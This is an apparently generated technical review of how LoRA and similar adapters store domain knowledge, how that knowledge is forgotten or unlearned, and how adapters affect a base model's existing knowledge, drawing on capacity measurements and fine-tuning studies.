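# Forgetting and unlearning of domain knowledge added by parameter-efficient fine-tuning

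## What does an adapter add to a frozen model, and what can be forgotten or unlearned?

Parameter-efficient fine-tuning methods adapt a pretrained language model to new material by training a small set of weights instead of all of them. The trained weights are the adapter, and the pretrained model, whose weights stay frozen during training, is the base model. An organisation can use these methods to add specialised knowledge, such as a hospital's treatment protocols or a machine's manuals, to a general model without the expense of retraining all of it. The best-known method is low-rank adaptation, or LoRA, which Hu, Shen and colleagues introduced in *LoRA* (2021).

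Knowledge added this way can also disappear. Later training may overwrite it, and a new version of the base model may make the adapter useless. Sometimes the owner wants to remove the knowledge, for example because a patient has withdrawn consent or a publisher has won a licensing dispute. Researchers call accidental loss forgetting and deliberate removal unlearning.

### Where a language model keeps what it knows

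A language model computes how probable each possible next word in a text is. It turns the text into vectors (lists of numbers) and passes them through a stack of layers, which transform them mostly by multiplying a vector x by a matrix of weights W. Training sets the weights, and the model stores facts only in these weights. For example, the fact that Paris is the capital of France exists in the model only as a tendency of these multiplications to make "Paris" likely after text such as "The capital of France is".

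Geva, Schuster and colleagues (2020), in *Transformer Feed-Forward Layers Are Key-Value Memories*, gave an influential account of how this works. They studied the transformer, the standard design for language models, in which attention layers carry information between positions in the text and feed-forward layers process each position by itself. The feed-forward layers hold about two-thirds of the weights. Leaving out constants, such a layer computes

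FF(x) = f(x Kᵀ) V

where K and V are weight matrices and f is a simple nonlinear function. Each row of K works as a key, whose product with x is large when the text fits some pattern. The matching row of V is a value, a vector that can push up the probability of certain next words. The layer's output is the sum of the values, each weighted by how strongly its key matched. Geva and colleagues sampled 160 keys from a 16-layer model and had graduate students read the 25 text fragments that activated each key most. The students found at least one recognisable pattern for every key. One key was active on text about television shows, another on phrases ending in "substitutes".

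The findings are less tidy than the word "memory" suggests. A typical input activated hundreds of key-value pairs in each layer, and in at least about 68% of cases the layer's top prediction differed from that of every individual pair. The values showed a link to the words that followed their keys' patterns only in the upper layers. Even there, a value's top word was the right one for about 3.5% of pairs, which is far above chance but far too low for a lookup table. If each fact is spread over many weights, and each weight serves many facts, then training on one subject can damage knowledge of another, and deleting a single row of weights can't erase a fact.

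### What LoRA adds, and how large it is

LoRA leaves W as it is and adds a second path beside it. A layer that used to output Wx now outputs

h = Wx + BAx

where A and B are two thin matrices and only they are trained. A has r rows and reduces x to r numbers; B has r columns and expands those numbers into a vector of full size. The number r is the rank. Hu and colleagues start B at zero, so at the first training step the adapted model behaves exactly like the base model. (They also multiply BAx by a constant, α/r, which acts much like a learning rate.)

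Written out term by term, the added part is

BAx = b₁(a₁·x) + b₂(a₂·x) + … + bᵣ(aᵣ·x)

with aᵢ a row of A and bᵢ a column of B. Each term measures how far the input points in one direction and adds a fixed vector to the output in proportion. This resembles the key-value pairs of the feed-forward layer, without the nonlinear function. At rank 16 each adapted matrix gains sixteen such terms, and everything the adapter has to add at that matrix must go through them.

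Adapting one matrix at rank r adds r(d_in + d_out) trained parameters, where d_in and d_out are the lengths of the layer's input and output vectors (Tan, Du and Feng, 2026, *How Much Can a LoRA Adapter Memorize?*). For a 4096 by 4096 matrix W and rank 16, that is 16 × 8,192 = 131,072 parameters, or about 0.8% of the 16.8 million in W. The proportion is similar for a whole model. *Heirloom* (Chen, Ni and colleagues, 2026), a study of personal adapters on phones, reports 17.4 million parameters for a rank-16 adapter on every projection matrix of Qwen3-1.7B, about 1% of that open model's 1.7 billion. The adapter file takes up 35 megabytes. How many facts it can hold has to be measured, because the parameter count alone does not determine it.

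Other methods put their trained numbers elsewhere. Bottleneck adapters are small two-step networks, inserted into the frozen model's layers, that compress each vector to a few dimensions and expand it again (Houlsby, Giurgiu and colleagues, 2019, *Parameter-Efficient Transfer Learning for NLP*). Prompt tuning trains a few vectors that are placed before the input as if they were extra words (Lester, Al-Rfou and Constant, 2021, *The Power of Scale for Parameter-Efficient Prompt Tuning*). (IA)³ learns vectors that rescale some of the model's internal activations entry by entry (Liu, Tam and colleagues, 2022, *Few-Shot Parameter-Efficient Fine-Tuning is Better and Cheaper than In-Context Learning*).

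### Separate or merged

After training, the owner of a LoRA adapter can keep it as a separate file or merge it into the base model, and this choice affects almost everything that can happen to the knowledge later. With a separate adapter, the software loads the base model, computes Wx and BAx separately, and adds the results. Merging computes W′ = W + BA once and stores W′ in place of W. Both versions give the same answers apart from rounding, but merging makes the adapted model as fast as the original. *BaLoRA* (2026) describes merging as the ordinary step before use. Bottleneck adapters can't be merged this way because a nonlinear function sits between their two matrices.

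Keeping adapters separate from the base model saves storage when there are many of them. Hu and colleagues estimated that a hundred adapted versions of GPT-3, which has 175 billion parameters, would take about 354 gigabytes as one base model plus a hundred adapters, compared with 35 terabytes as full copies. Switching off a separate adapter also restores the base model exactly.

After merging, nothing in the 16.8 million numbers of W′ marks which part came from the base model and which from the adapter. Hu and colleagues point out that subtracting BA recovers W, but this requires a saved copy of the adapter, which someone who downloaded only the merged model doesn't have. If further training has changed W′ by Δ, subtracting BA yields W + Δ, and Δ may carry traces of the adapter's knowledge because it was learned with that knowledge in place. Deleting a separate adapter is therefore a well-defined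 operation, whatever it achieves, while removing the adapter's knowledge from a merged model means changing weights that also hold everything else the model knows.

### Facts, skills and style

An adapter can add declarative knowledge, meaning statements that are true or false, such as which drug a protocol prescribes or what an error code stands for. It can also add a skill, such as writing database queries, or a style, such as a house tone for letters. Findings about one do not automatically hold for another. Hu and colleagues reported that a rank of one or two was enough for GPT-3, but their tasks for that model included turning questions into database queries and summarising conversations. The base model could presumably do much of that already, and the adapter only had to draw it out. Adding a few thousand facts the base model has never seen is a different task. The phone adapters of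 Chen and colleagues store habits, such as which of fifteen tags a particular person gives to a film, so they provide little evidence about facts either way.

*TOFU* (Maini, Feng and colleagues, 2024) provides a cleaner test bed for facts, with twenty questions and answers on each of 200 invented authors. These authors do not occur in any pretraining data, so apart from lucky guesses, any specific details that a fine-tuned model gives correctly must come from the fine-tuning.

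The line between facts and skills is not sharp. In *Position*, Yoon, Jun and No (2026) note that some facts imply others, so a developer who wants a model to forget that Paris is the capital of France must also decide what to do about "the Eiffel Tower is in the capital of France". They also describe "derived capabilities", which are abilities that a model develops from its training data but that extend beyond it. Suppose a developer trains a model on someone else's worked solutions to mathematics problems without permission and must later remove them. The model may then fail on every one of those problems and still be better at mathematics because it trained on them. A test that repeats the training questions would not detect that remaining benefit.

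### Four kinds of loss

McCloskey and Cohen described catastrophic forgetting in 1989, after training a small network on 17 sums involving the number one and then on 17 involving the number two. *Catastrophic forgetting in connectionist networks* (French, 1999) reports that the network's score on the first set fell from 100% to 20% within five trials on the second, and to zero by the fifteenth. The term now covers any sharp loss of earlier knowledge or skill caused by training on something new. French attributes the forgetting to the single set of shared weights that also lets a network generalise. A network that scores zero may still retain some of what it learned. Other researchers soon found that a network that seemed to have forgotten everything could often relearn it very quickly, though later work showed that this was not always so.

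With adapters, four different losses tend to go under the same few words.

An active adapter can interfere with the base model's own knowledge. LoRA preserves the pretrained weights, and for that reason the survey *Low-Rank Adaptation for Foundation Models* (Yang, Chen and colleagues, 2025) lists protection from catastrophic forgetting among its advantages. But the layer's output is now Wx + BAx, and the second term is computed for every input, including those unrelated to the new domain. The usual summary, which *Can Muon Fine-tune Adam-Pretrained Models?* (2026) takes from earlier work by Biderman and colleagues, is that LoRA learns less and forgets less than full fine-tuning. If the adapter is kept separate, the owner can undo the forgetting that still occurs by switching the adapter off.

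Later training can overwrite what the adapter itself holds. As in McCloskey and Cohen's experiment with a small network, the same matrices A and B are trained on new material, and nothing in the procedure protects what they learned before. Houlsby and colleagues claimed "perfect memory of previous tasks" for their method. This holds when each task has its own adapter and the shared weights are frozen, because training on one task then doesn't change the weights another task uses. It no longer holds once someone trains an existing adapter further, or merges it into the model and trains the merged weights.

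An adapter can also work less well, or not at all, without changing, because its weights were fitted to the vectors that one particular base model produces. When Chen and colleagues moved personal adapters from Qwen3-4B to a further-trained release with the same architecture, accuracy fell by 7.2 percentage points. They could not load the old adapters into the next generation of the model, which has different layers.

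Finally, people also remove knowledge on purpose, and the concern is then that too little will be lost rather than too much. Accidental forgetting is weak evidence that knowledge can be removed on demand, because it affects whatever the new training happens to disturb and may leave intact the one item that had to be removed.

### What counts as unlearning

Definitions of deliberate removal split the training data D into a forget set F, whose influence should be removed, and a retain set R, whose influence should stay. The natural standard of comparison is a model trained from scratch on R alone.

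Exact unlearning guarantees that no remaining part of the system was trained on F. Yoon and colleagues' formal definition requires the procedure to produce the same distribution of models as retraining on R. It compares distributions because training involves chance, so two retrainings on the same data end with different weights. *Machine Unlearning* (2019) describes a standard method, which splits the data into shards, trains a separate model on each, and combines their answers. A deletion request then requires retraining only the model whose shard held the deleted data.

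Approximate unlearning changes the weights of the trained model so that it behaves as if it had never seen F, without that guarantee. Stricter versions put a number on the remaining difference. One, borrowed from differential privacy, compares the unlearned model Θ′ with the retrained model Θ_R and requires, for every set S of possible outcomes,

Pr[Θ′ ∈ S] ≤ e^ε · Pr[Θ_R ∈ S] + δ

and the same with the two models exchanged. When ε and δ are close to zero, nobody could reliably tell which of the two procedures produced a given model. Work on language models usually settles for less. *FIT to Forget* (2026), for example, calls exact methods prohibitively expensive at that scale and aims for similar behaviour.

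The compute needed for retraining is a weaker objection when the data was added through an adapter, because only a new adapter has to be trained on R and the base model stays unchanged. *Distribution Preference Optimization* (2025) lists the usual forget sets in TOFU, the largest of which covers 10% of the invented authors. That leaves 400 questions to forget and 3,600 to keep, and training a comparison model on the 3,600 takes little compute. This assumes that the base model did not learn the same facts in pretraining, which is true for invented authors but much less certain for medicine or law.

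A retrained model may also still answer questions about the forget set. If a clinic withdraws ten reports out of thousands that describe the same treatment, a model trained on the others still learns the treatment. That result satisfies a privacy request, but not someone who wants the treatment removed from the model. *We Should Distinguish Unlearning From Untraining* (Triantafillou, Humayun and colleagues, 2026) therefore proposes "untraining" for removing the influence of given examples and keeps "unlearning" for removing the whole concept those examples represent. Yoon and colleagues propose nearly the reverse, reserving "machine unlearning" for matching the retrained model and using other names, such as suppression, editing or refusal, for the rest. The disagreement is partly about words, but a test can only show success at one aim or the other. For example, a model that declines every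 question about the forget set discloses nothing, but it doesn't match a retrained model that would have answered some of them correctly.

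## How much domain knowledge can an adapter hold?

If a model gives the wrong dose for a drug months after its adapter went into use, later training may have damaged the adapter, or the adapter may never have stored the dose. The wrong answer alone doesn't show which. Telling the two apart requires knowing how much an adapter can hold and how much of that capacity ordinary training fills.

### Capacity in bits

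Ordinary text is a poor measure of how much a model has stored, because a model may predict a sentence from a hospital manual either because it memorised the sentence or because it has learned how such manuals usually read. Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues (2025), in *How much do language models memorize?*, avoided this ambiguity by training models on sequences of random tokens (tokens are the words and word pieces that a language model reads and writes). Random sequences have no grammar or subject matter, so a model can predict one better than chance only if it has stored that sequence. GPT-style models trained from scratch held about 3.6 bits per parameter.

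Tan and colleagues applied the method to adapters. A model that assigns a sequence x the probability p(x) can be used to compress x to ℓ(x) = −log₂ p(x) bits, its codelength. If x comes from a known distribution Q, a model that has stored nothing about x needs at least −log₂ Q(x) bits on average. The memorised bits are the saving:

m(x) = max(0, −log₂ Q(x) − ℓ(x))

Each token is one of 2,048 equally likely values, so it carries log₂ 2,048 = 11 bits, and a 64-token sequence carries 704 bits. If the adapted model gave every correct token a probability of one half, ℓ(x) would be 64 bits and the adapter would have memorised the other 640. The total stored is the sum of m(x) over the training set, and the capacity is the largest total across several training set sizes. On sequences outside the training set, the measure stayed below 0.25 bits per sequence, as expected.

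Most of the measurements used a very small base model with 2.2 million parameters, because that made long training affordable. After 256,000 training steps, Tan and colleagues obtained these values:

| What they trained | Trained parameters | Bits per parameter |
|---|---|---|
| The whole model | 2.2 million | 3.95 |
| LoRA on all matrices, rank 16 | 197,000 | 3.40 |
| LoRA on feed-forward layers, rank 5 | 38,000 | 3.06 |
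| LoRA on all matrices, rank 3 | 37,000 | 2.99 |
| LoRA on all matrices, rank 1 | 12,000 | 2.39 |
| LoRA on attention layers, rank 8 | 37,000 | 2.03 |
| Prompt tuning | 36,000 | 0.19 |

LoRA stored 2.0 to 3.4 bits per trained parameter, somewhat less than full fine-tuning did. Rank-1 adapters on two ordinary pretrained models, Qwen2.5-0.5B and Qwen2.5-1.5B, stored 2.0 to 2.5 bits per parameter, and the amount was still rising when training stopped.

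An adapter's capacity depends on its placement as well as its size. At about 37,000 parameters, an adapter on the feed-forward (MLP) layers stored 1.5 times as much as one on the attention layers. On Qwen2.5-0.5B the difference was more than fourfold, at 2.27 bits per parameter against 0.53, though that model's attention adapter was sensitive to the learning rate, so better tuning might narrow the gap. Tan and colleagues suggest that feed-forward adapters store more because they change the vector at the current position directly, while attention adapters have to work through averages over earlier positions.

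Pretraining the base model did not help the adapter store more random data. On a base model with random weights, a rank-16 adapter stored only 0.71 bits per parameter, because the frozen output layer capped every token's probability at about 2%. When Tan and colleagues also trained a single number that scaled the output, the adapter stored 3.23 bits per parameter, compared with 2.96 for the same set-up on a pretrained model.

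The rank-16 phone adapters of Chen and colleagues each have 17.4 million parameters. At 2 bits per parameter, one adapter could hold 34.8 million bits, or about 4.4 megabytes, an eighth of its 35-megabyte file. This figure is an extrapolation, because Tan and colleagues measured rank 16 only on models with 2.2 and 8.1 million parameters, and nobody has run the test on this adapter. It is also a rough ceiling for random data, since longer training might raise it, and it can't be converted into a number of usable facts. The model has to produce a usable fact in response to questions in many different wordings, and ordinary fine-tuning stops long before an adapter is full.

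### Phone numbers and false facts

In *Understanding LoRA as Knowledge Memory*, Back, Lee and colleagues (2026) tested adapters on lists of facts ranging from 1,000 to 20,000 tokens. They trained adapters of rank 2 to 1,024 on Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen3-8B, two open models with about eight billion parameters each. Their PhoneBook test pairs invented names with invented phone numbers, and an answer counts only if every character is right. CounterFact, an older test, uses statements that contradict what the model learned in pretraining, such as "Paris is in Italy". It is scored by how often the model prefers the false answer after training.

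Adapters with higher ranks stored more knowledge. With 8,000 to 14,000 tokens of CounterFact, the score rose steadily from rank 2 to rank 1,024, although the gains shrank at the higher ranks. At any fixed rank, performance held up to a certain amount of data and then fell sharply, and lower ranks reached that point with less data. Back and colleagues call this saturation and advise matching the rank to the amount of knowledge.

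These adapters probably weren't full in the sense of the previous section. A PhoneBook entry takes roughly 25 tokens, so 20,000 tokens make about 800 entries. Each ten-digit number carries 33 bits, so the whole list carries about 27,000 bits. A rank-2 adapter on Llama-3.1-8B has around six million parameters and, at 2 bits per parameter, could store several hundred times as much. But every run lasted 1,500 steps of eight examples, or 12,000 examples. If each example held one entry, an adapter saw each entry 300 times when the list had 40 entries, but only 15 times when it had 800. The test therefore can't separate lack of room from lack of training. Tan and colleagues trained for at least 16,000 steps with larger batches for this reason.

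*How LoRA Remembers?* (Xu, Hong and colleagues, 2026) supports the second explanation. It also used PhoneBook, and with ordinary training a rank-64 adapter on Llama-3.1-8B reproduced 59.3% of the numbers exactly. When training concentrated on the tokens the model still predicted poorly, an adapter of the same rank reproduced all of the numbers.

The same doubt applies to Back and colleagues' most quoted practical finding, that low ranks are the most efficient. They divided the largest amount of data an adapter could learn while staying above a chosen score by its number of parameters, and the result peaked at around rank 4. Tan and colleagues found the opposite trend, with bits per parameter rising from 2.39 at rank 1 to 3.40 at rank 16. The two probably measured different things. Tan and colleagues gave each adapter more data than it could hold and trained for a long time. The largest list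 in Back and colleagues' fact tests had 20,000 tokens. If a high-rank adapter could learn the whole list to the required score, the test couldn't measure its spare capacity, but its extra parameters still lowered its efficiency. Low rank may well be the most efficient choice for someone with a small, fixed list of facts and little time to train, but that doesn't mean large adapters store information less densely. Back and colleagues also see low-rank efficiency as a reason to spread knowledge over several small adapters, which requires a way to pick the right one for each question.

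The two studies' results on adapter placement agree where both tested it. Adapters on only the feed-forward layers did better than those on only the attention layers in every PhoneBook and CounterFact setting, although some low-rank adapters restricted to part of the model failed to train reliably.

### Raw documents make poor teaching material

Domain knowledge usually comes as documents rather than lists. For their PaperQA test, Back and colleagues took the introductions of 15 recent machine learning papers and had a language model write 30 questions about each, covering specific facts, relations between ideas, and the line of argument. Another model, GPT-4.1, graded the answers from 0 to 10. All the adapters had rank 16 and differed only in their training material, which was the original text, question-and-answer pairs, summaries, rewrites, or a mixture of these. GPT-4.1 wrote everything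 except the original text.

| Training material | Llama-3.1-8B | Qwen3-8B |
|---|---|---|
| Original text | 3.19 | 4.59 |
| 40 question-and-answer pairs per paper | 5.89 | 5.41 |
| Pairs and 8 summaries | 6.38 | 5.66 |
| Original, pairs, summaries and 4 rewrites | 6.82 | 5.61 |

Each of the three formats beat the original text on its own. The full mixture more than doubled Llama's score but raised Qwen's by only about one point. Question-and-answer pairs helped most, which Back and colleagues attribute partly to their resemblance to the test. The pairs may also have helped because an introduction is only about 950 tokens long, so forty questions about it must cover much of what the thirty test questions ask. The results are therefore good evidence that an adapter learns poorly from raw text, but weaker evidence of how well it would answer questions that its training pairs didn't cover.

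Figuerola Hurtado (2026), in *Data Quality over Capacity*, found a similar effect in a different setting. An adapter trained on question-and-answer pairs from 15 documents reached 57.7% accuracy. Doubling the rank added three points. Shortening the model answers to between one and six words, and dropping trivia and duplicates, raised accuracy to 85.7%. Some of this gain may come from an easier test, because dropping a claim from the training data probably also removed its test questions, and short answers are easier to reproduce. All the runs also used a single random seed. Still, the gain is too large to dismiss, and editing the data takes fewer resources than using a bigger adapter.

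### When LoRA matches full fine-tuning

*LoRA Without Regret* (2025), a research post by the AI company Thinking Machines Lab, gives the best-known answer to whether training all the weights works better than training an adapter. The lab compared LoRA at ranks 1 to 512 with full fine-tuning on Llama 3 and Qwen3 models, searching for the best learning rate in each case. LoRA learned as much as full fine-tuning from the same number of examples, and reached the same final performance, under two conditions.

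The first is that LoRA adapts all the layers, especially the feed-forward layers. An attention-only adapter of rank 256 did worse than a feed-forward adapter of rank 128, even though both had about 250 million parameters.

The second condition is that the adapter has enough capacity for the information in the training data. The lab estimates the amount of information from the model's prediction loss on its first pass through the data, and for typical datasets it comes to around one bit per token. At that rate, an adapter with room for 35 million bits could hold about 35 million tokens of ordinary text. The estimate is for memorising the whole dataset; learning its general patterns takes less capacity. When the data exceeded the adapter's capacity, LoRA kept learning, but more slowly than full fine-tuning. This fits the earlier finding by Biderman and colleagues that LoRA learns less on very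 large datasets.

How much an adapter learns also depends on the training settings. The best learning rate for LoRA was about ten times the best one for full fine-tuning. In some tests, large training batches hurt LoRA's performance more than full fine-tuning's, and a higher rank did not help.

The supervised experiments covered instruction following and reasoning and measured success by prediction loss, so they don't settle the question for new facts or for behaviour. Two later studies found that LoRA performed well below full fine-tuning. In *GRAFT* (2026), a model must name relevant scientific papers from memory. Full fine-tuning of a one-billion-parameter Llama model found 32% of the relevant papers within its first twenty suggestions, while LoRA found 23.0% at rank 128 and 23.7% at rank 256. *GRAFT* attributes the gap to a lack of capacity, but doubling the rank, which should roughly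 double the capacity, barely changed the result. The training settings are at least as likely a cause, since the LoRA learning rate was only four times the full fine-tuning rate, and *GRAFT* reports no search for a better one.

The other case is harder to dismiss. Dennis, Shabahang and colleagues (2026), in *Procedural Knowledge Is Not Low-Rank*, trained models to carry out procedures with many branches, such as booking a trip or handling an insurance claim. On the travel task, full fine-tuning scored 4.11 out of 5 for correct completion of the procedure, and LoRA scored between 2.10 and 2.54. The LoRA models nearly always finished the conversation, but they skipped decisions or ended too early. Yet their prediction loss on unseen conversations was lower than the fully fine-tuned model's (0.81 against 0.89 in the rank-32 comparison). So models with equal loss, the basis of the lab's supervised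 comparison, may still behave differently.

Dennis and colleagues also analysed the weight changes made by full fine-tuning and found that the best possible rank-128 approximation captures only 43 to 51% of them, measured by the sum of their squares. They conclude that procedural knowledge needs high rank. This is weaker evidence than the behavioural scores, because one training method can spread its changes widely even when a compact solution exists. The fall in scores from rank 32 to rank 128 also doesn't show that extra rank does harm. They used the same learning rate at every rank, with a scaling factor that did not shrink as the rank grew, which usually calls for a lower learning rate at higher ranks. Still, the large gap at every rank is a reason to test behaviour directly before trusting an adapter with a complicated protocol.

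### What supervised and reinforcement training store

The training method also affects how much information goes into an adapter. In supervised fine-tuning, the model sees the correct answer and learns to predict each of its tokens. In reinforcement learning, the model produces its own answers, a checker rewards the good ones, and training makes those more likely. Thinking Machines Lab argues that with the usual methods, the reward provides only about one bit of information per answer, regardless of length. Training on 10,000 mathematics problems with 32 attempts at each would supply at most 320,000 bits. A rank-1 adapter on Llama-3.1-8B has three million parameters, and in the lab's experiments rank 1 was enough to match full fine-tuning.

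*Learning to Reason in 13 Parameters* (2026) reports that Qwen3-8B reached 94.7% on a set of school mathematics problems with only 13 trained parameters. Thirteen parameters can't store the mathematics needed to solve these problems, so the training must have drawn on abilities that the base model already had.

Tan and colleagues tested the difference directly. They trained the same rank-4 adapter on Qwen2.5-0.5B-Instruct with supervised fine-tuning and with GRPO, a common reinforcement learning method that samples a group of answers to each prompt and compares their rewards. They planted secrets among the ordinary training examples, such as a random two-digit code for an invented user. The secrets appeared only in the answers, so a model could give the code later only if the adapter had stored it.

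Supervised fine-tuning stored 92% of the bits in the two-digit codes and 60% of those in a set of eight-digit identifiers. GRPO stored none of either. During GRPO training, the model never produced a correct eight-digit identifier, so it never received a reward for one. Even for a two-digit code planted 64 times, at most ten of the model's 1,536 attempts were correct.

GRPO stores some details of its training examples when the model can already produce the answers. On three-digit addition, supervised fine-tuning and GRPO both reached about 94% accuracy. Compared with adapters trained on other sums, the supervised adapter had stored about 193 bits specific to its 2,000 training examples, and the GRPO adapter about 57. These results come from one small model and artificial tasks, but the mechanism is general enough to matter in practice. Rewards alone will rarely teach a protocol the base model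 has never seen, or a patient's details that someone may later want removed. Such information has to enter through supervised training or something like it.

### Why an overfull or badly taught adapter looks like one that forgets

Suppose a hospital trains a new adapter from scratch every quarter on a growing collection of protocols. In autumn, the model fails on questions it answered correctly in spring. No later training has overwritten anything in the autumn adapter, though the staff would naturally say the model has forgotten.

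Tan and colleagues saw this pattern with random sequences. A rank-1 adapter on Qwen2.5-0.5B stored 93% of the information in 1,600 sequences. Fresh adapters of the same size, trained for the same number of steps, stored 54% with 3,200 sequences and 0% with 6,400. The measure doesn't count partial learning that has not yet beaten chance, so 0% doesn't mean the adapter learned nothing. An adapter trained on too much material can fail to learn items that it would have learned from a smaller set.

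Figuerola Hurtado found the same with documents. At rank 64, the share of questions answered correctly fell from 71% with 25 documents to 50% with 50, and doubling the rank raised it to 64%. He proposes a way to tell whether the adapter has too little capacity or the documents are interfering with each other. When an adapter is too small, accuracy falls across all documents and the training loss settles at a higher level. With interference, the loss stays low, but the model increasingly answers questions about one document with information from another. This test is useful as a first check, though it is based on single runs with one model.

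A third cause, a learning rate that is too high, can look like either of the other two. With 99 documents, raising the rank from 128 to 256 lowered the score from 55% to 47%, which looked like a limit on what a larger adapter could do. Halving the learning rate raised the score to 62%.

Average loss can also hide gaps in what the adapter learned. Xu and colleagues point out that when a model always writes its most probable next token, it is certain to choose the correct token if that token's probability is above one half, but below that it may choose another. Take a ten-digit phone number in which nine of the correct digits have a probability of 0.99 and one has 0.4. The average loss is about 0.10, far below the 0.69 that corresponds to a probability of one half, yet the model may get the number wrong every time. A digit at 0.51 comes out right, but a very small change to the weights can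 make it wrong. Facts learned this weakly are likely to be the first forgotten in any later update, and a test that records only right or wrong answers would make the forgetting look sudden.

The wording of the training data can also limit how well a model can use a fact it has learned. O'Neill, Kirkby and colleagues (2026) found in *Can a Language Model Continually Learn Facts in its Weights?* that models taught by repeating one statement could often state the new fact but not apply it, even before any further training.

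A fair test of forgetting therefore has to start right after the adapter is trained, with questions that test whether the model can recall each fact under several wordings and apply it. Only items the model answers correctly at that point can later count as negative flips, which are items answered correctly before an update and wrongly after it.

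## What does an adapter cost the base model's own knowledge?

A hospital that trains an adapter on its protocols probably still expects the model to answer ordinary pharmacology questions correctly. Freezing the base weights W doesn't guarantee this, because the layer's output for an input x is Wx + BAx. The second term is zero only if BA maps x to zero, for example because x is orthogonal to every row of A. Training on the protocols doesn't push the term toward zero for inputs that never occur in them, so the adapter usually changes the layer's output for a question about an unrelated drug too.

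A small addition can change an answer. Suppose the base model's final scores are 12.0 for the right drug and 11.5 for a wrong one. If an adapter raises the first score by 0.1 and the second by 0.8, the wrong drug now scores higher, 12.3 to 12.1, although no number in W has changed. Switching off a separate adapter restores the old answer, so the owner can avoid such errors on questions clearly outside the domain. That doesn't help with a question that needs both the protocol and general medicine.

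### How much LoRA forgets compared with full fine-tuning

In *LoRA Learns Less and Forgets Less*, Biderman, Portes and colleagues (2024) trained Llama-2-7B on code and on mathematics, using both continued pretraining and instruction tuning. Continued pretraining used up to 20 billion tokens of raw Python code or mathematical web pages. Instruction tuning used 73 million tokens of programming questions with answers, or 103 million of mathematics questions, repeated up to 16 times. The adapters had ranks of 16, 64 and 256, and the researchers tuned the learning rate separately for each method.

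Biderman and colleagues used HumanEval, a set of 164 Python problems, and GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, to measure what the models learned. They measured forgetting by averaging the scores on three multiple-choice tests of common sense and school science.

| Training | Target test, LoRA | Target test, full | General tests, LoRA | General tests, full |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Code, continued pretraining | 22.4% | 26.3% | 61.7% | 54.5% |
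| Mathematics, continued pretraining | 20.3% | 29.3% | 61.6% | 61.3% |
| Code, instruction tuning | 49.8% | 49.7% | 50.9% | 41.4% |
| Mathematics, instruction tuning | 63.4% | 64.2% | 56.7% | 55.9% |

The LoRA figures are for rank 256, except the 50.9%, which is for rank 64. The target scores are each method's best and can come from a different point in training than the general scores.

LoRA protected general ability well when the model was trained on code, but at rank 256 it hardly protected it at all when the model was trained on mathematics. Lower-rank adapters forgot less but also learned less. As Biderman and colleagues point out, any model that changes less will forget less, so the useful comparison is between models that have learned the same amount. By that comparison, LoRA did better than full fine-tuning for code. In instruction tuning, the rank-256 adapter matched full fine-tuning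 on HumanEval and forgot less. For mathematics, full fine-tuning offered the better trade-off between learning and forgetting.

Shuttleworth, Andreas and colleagues (2024), in *LoRA vs Full Fine-tuning*, made the same comparison with RoBERTa-base, a small, older language model, on six classification tasks. LoRA and full fine-tuning reached about the same accuracy, but LoRA forgot less. At high learning rates, however, LoRA forgot more than full fine-tuning, with no gain in task accuracy.

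### Intruder dimensions

To find out what the forgetting consists of, Shuttleworth and colleagues compared the weight matrices before and after training. Their tool was the singular value decomposition, which writes any matrix as a sum of simple terms:

W = σ₁u₁v₁ᵀ + σ₂u₂v₂ᵀ + …

Each term works like one term of an adapter, with v as the input direction, u as the vector added to the output, and σ as the strength. The u vectors are at right angles to each other, and so are the v vectors. The terms run from the largest singular value σ to the smallest, so the first terms affect the output most.

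Shuttleworth and colleagues decompose the original matrix W and the fine-tuned matrix W′. They then compute the cosine between each of the ten leading u vectors of W′ and every u vector of W (a cosine of 1 means the same direction, and 0 means a right angle). If a vector's highest cosine is below a chosen threshold, it does not closely match any u vector of W, and they call it an intruder dimension.

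Fully fine-tuned models had almost no new directions among their ten leading vectors, and full fine-tuning had only slightly adjusted the existing ones. LoRA models had many new directions, at ranks up to at least 256 on Llama-2-7B, though an adapter of rank 2,048 trained on mathematics had none.

A simple case shows how an intruder can arise. A random direction v in a space of 4,096 dimensions has a cosine of around 1/64 with a typical singular vector of W, so it is nearly at right angles to all of them. Adding λvvᵀ to W, with λ larger than σ₁, makes v nearly the leading singular vector of the sum. A low-rank adapter has to put everything it learned into a few terms, which can become large enough to have this effect. Higher learning rates produced more intruders, and training only B, with A fixed, produced fewer.

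The number of intruder dimensions rose with forgetting across training runs (a rank correlation of 0.97 for RoBERTa and 0.59 for Llama-2-7B), but both could result from training too hard. So Shuttleworth and colleagues intervened on the finished models. They took the strongest intruder in each matrix, with its singular value σ and vectors u and v, and rescaled it:

W_λ = W′ + (λ − 1)σuvᵀ

The intruder is unchanged at λ = 1 and removed at λ = 0. Forgetting here means the rise in prediction loss on text like that used in pretraining. For a rank-256 adapter trained on mathematics, λ = 0.3 removed 33% of the forgetting and lowered test accuracy by only 0.1%. At rank 16, the same scaling removed 47% of the forgetting but lowered accuracy by 15%. A milder λ of 0.7 removed 28% and lowered accuracy by 2.7%. Weakening an original singular vector of similar strength instead increased forgetting.

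That control is good evidence that intruder dimensions cause some of the forgetting, but the claim that forgetting is "vastly localized" in them is stronger than the results support. At λ = 0.3, forgetting fell by 12% to 51% across the models and tasks, so more than half of it remained in most cases. Some of the remainder may come from weaker intruders, which the intervention did not change.

Merging one adapter after another makes the problem worse. Shuttleworth and colleagues trained RoBERTa on six tasks, merging each adapter before starting the next. Each task added more intruders, and performance on earlier tasks fell faster than with full fine-tuning. They recommend keeping adapters separate and suggest counting intruders to choose between two adapters that do equally well on the target task, since the count requires no test data.

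### What new facts do to old ones

A general benchmark can hide the loss of particular facts, so Pletenev, Marina and colleagues (2025), in *How Much Knowledge Can You Pack into a LoRA Adapter*, checked individual facts before and after training. They asked Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct 21,036 questions, each with ten different prompts. The model always answered 2,732 of them correctly and never answered 14,373 correctly. They then trained rank-1 adapters on 1 to 3,000 of these unknown facts and asked all the questions again.

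The adapters learned up to 500 new facts almost perfectly. The table shows how many of the 2,732 well-known facts the model could no longer produce under any of the ten prompts.

| New facts added | Well-known facts lost | Share of the 2,732 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5 | 0.2% |
| 10 | 409 | 15% |
| 50 | 392 | 14% |
| 100 | 314 | 11% |

Training an adapter on ten facts damaged the base model's own knowledge more than training it on a hundred. One reason is that an adapter trained on very few examples can make the model repeat a few answers. After training on ten facts, the model gave half as many distinct answers as before, and it named one French town, Alençon, 9,393 times in about 210,000 answers.

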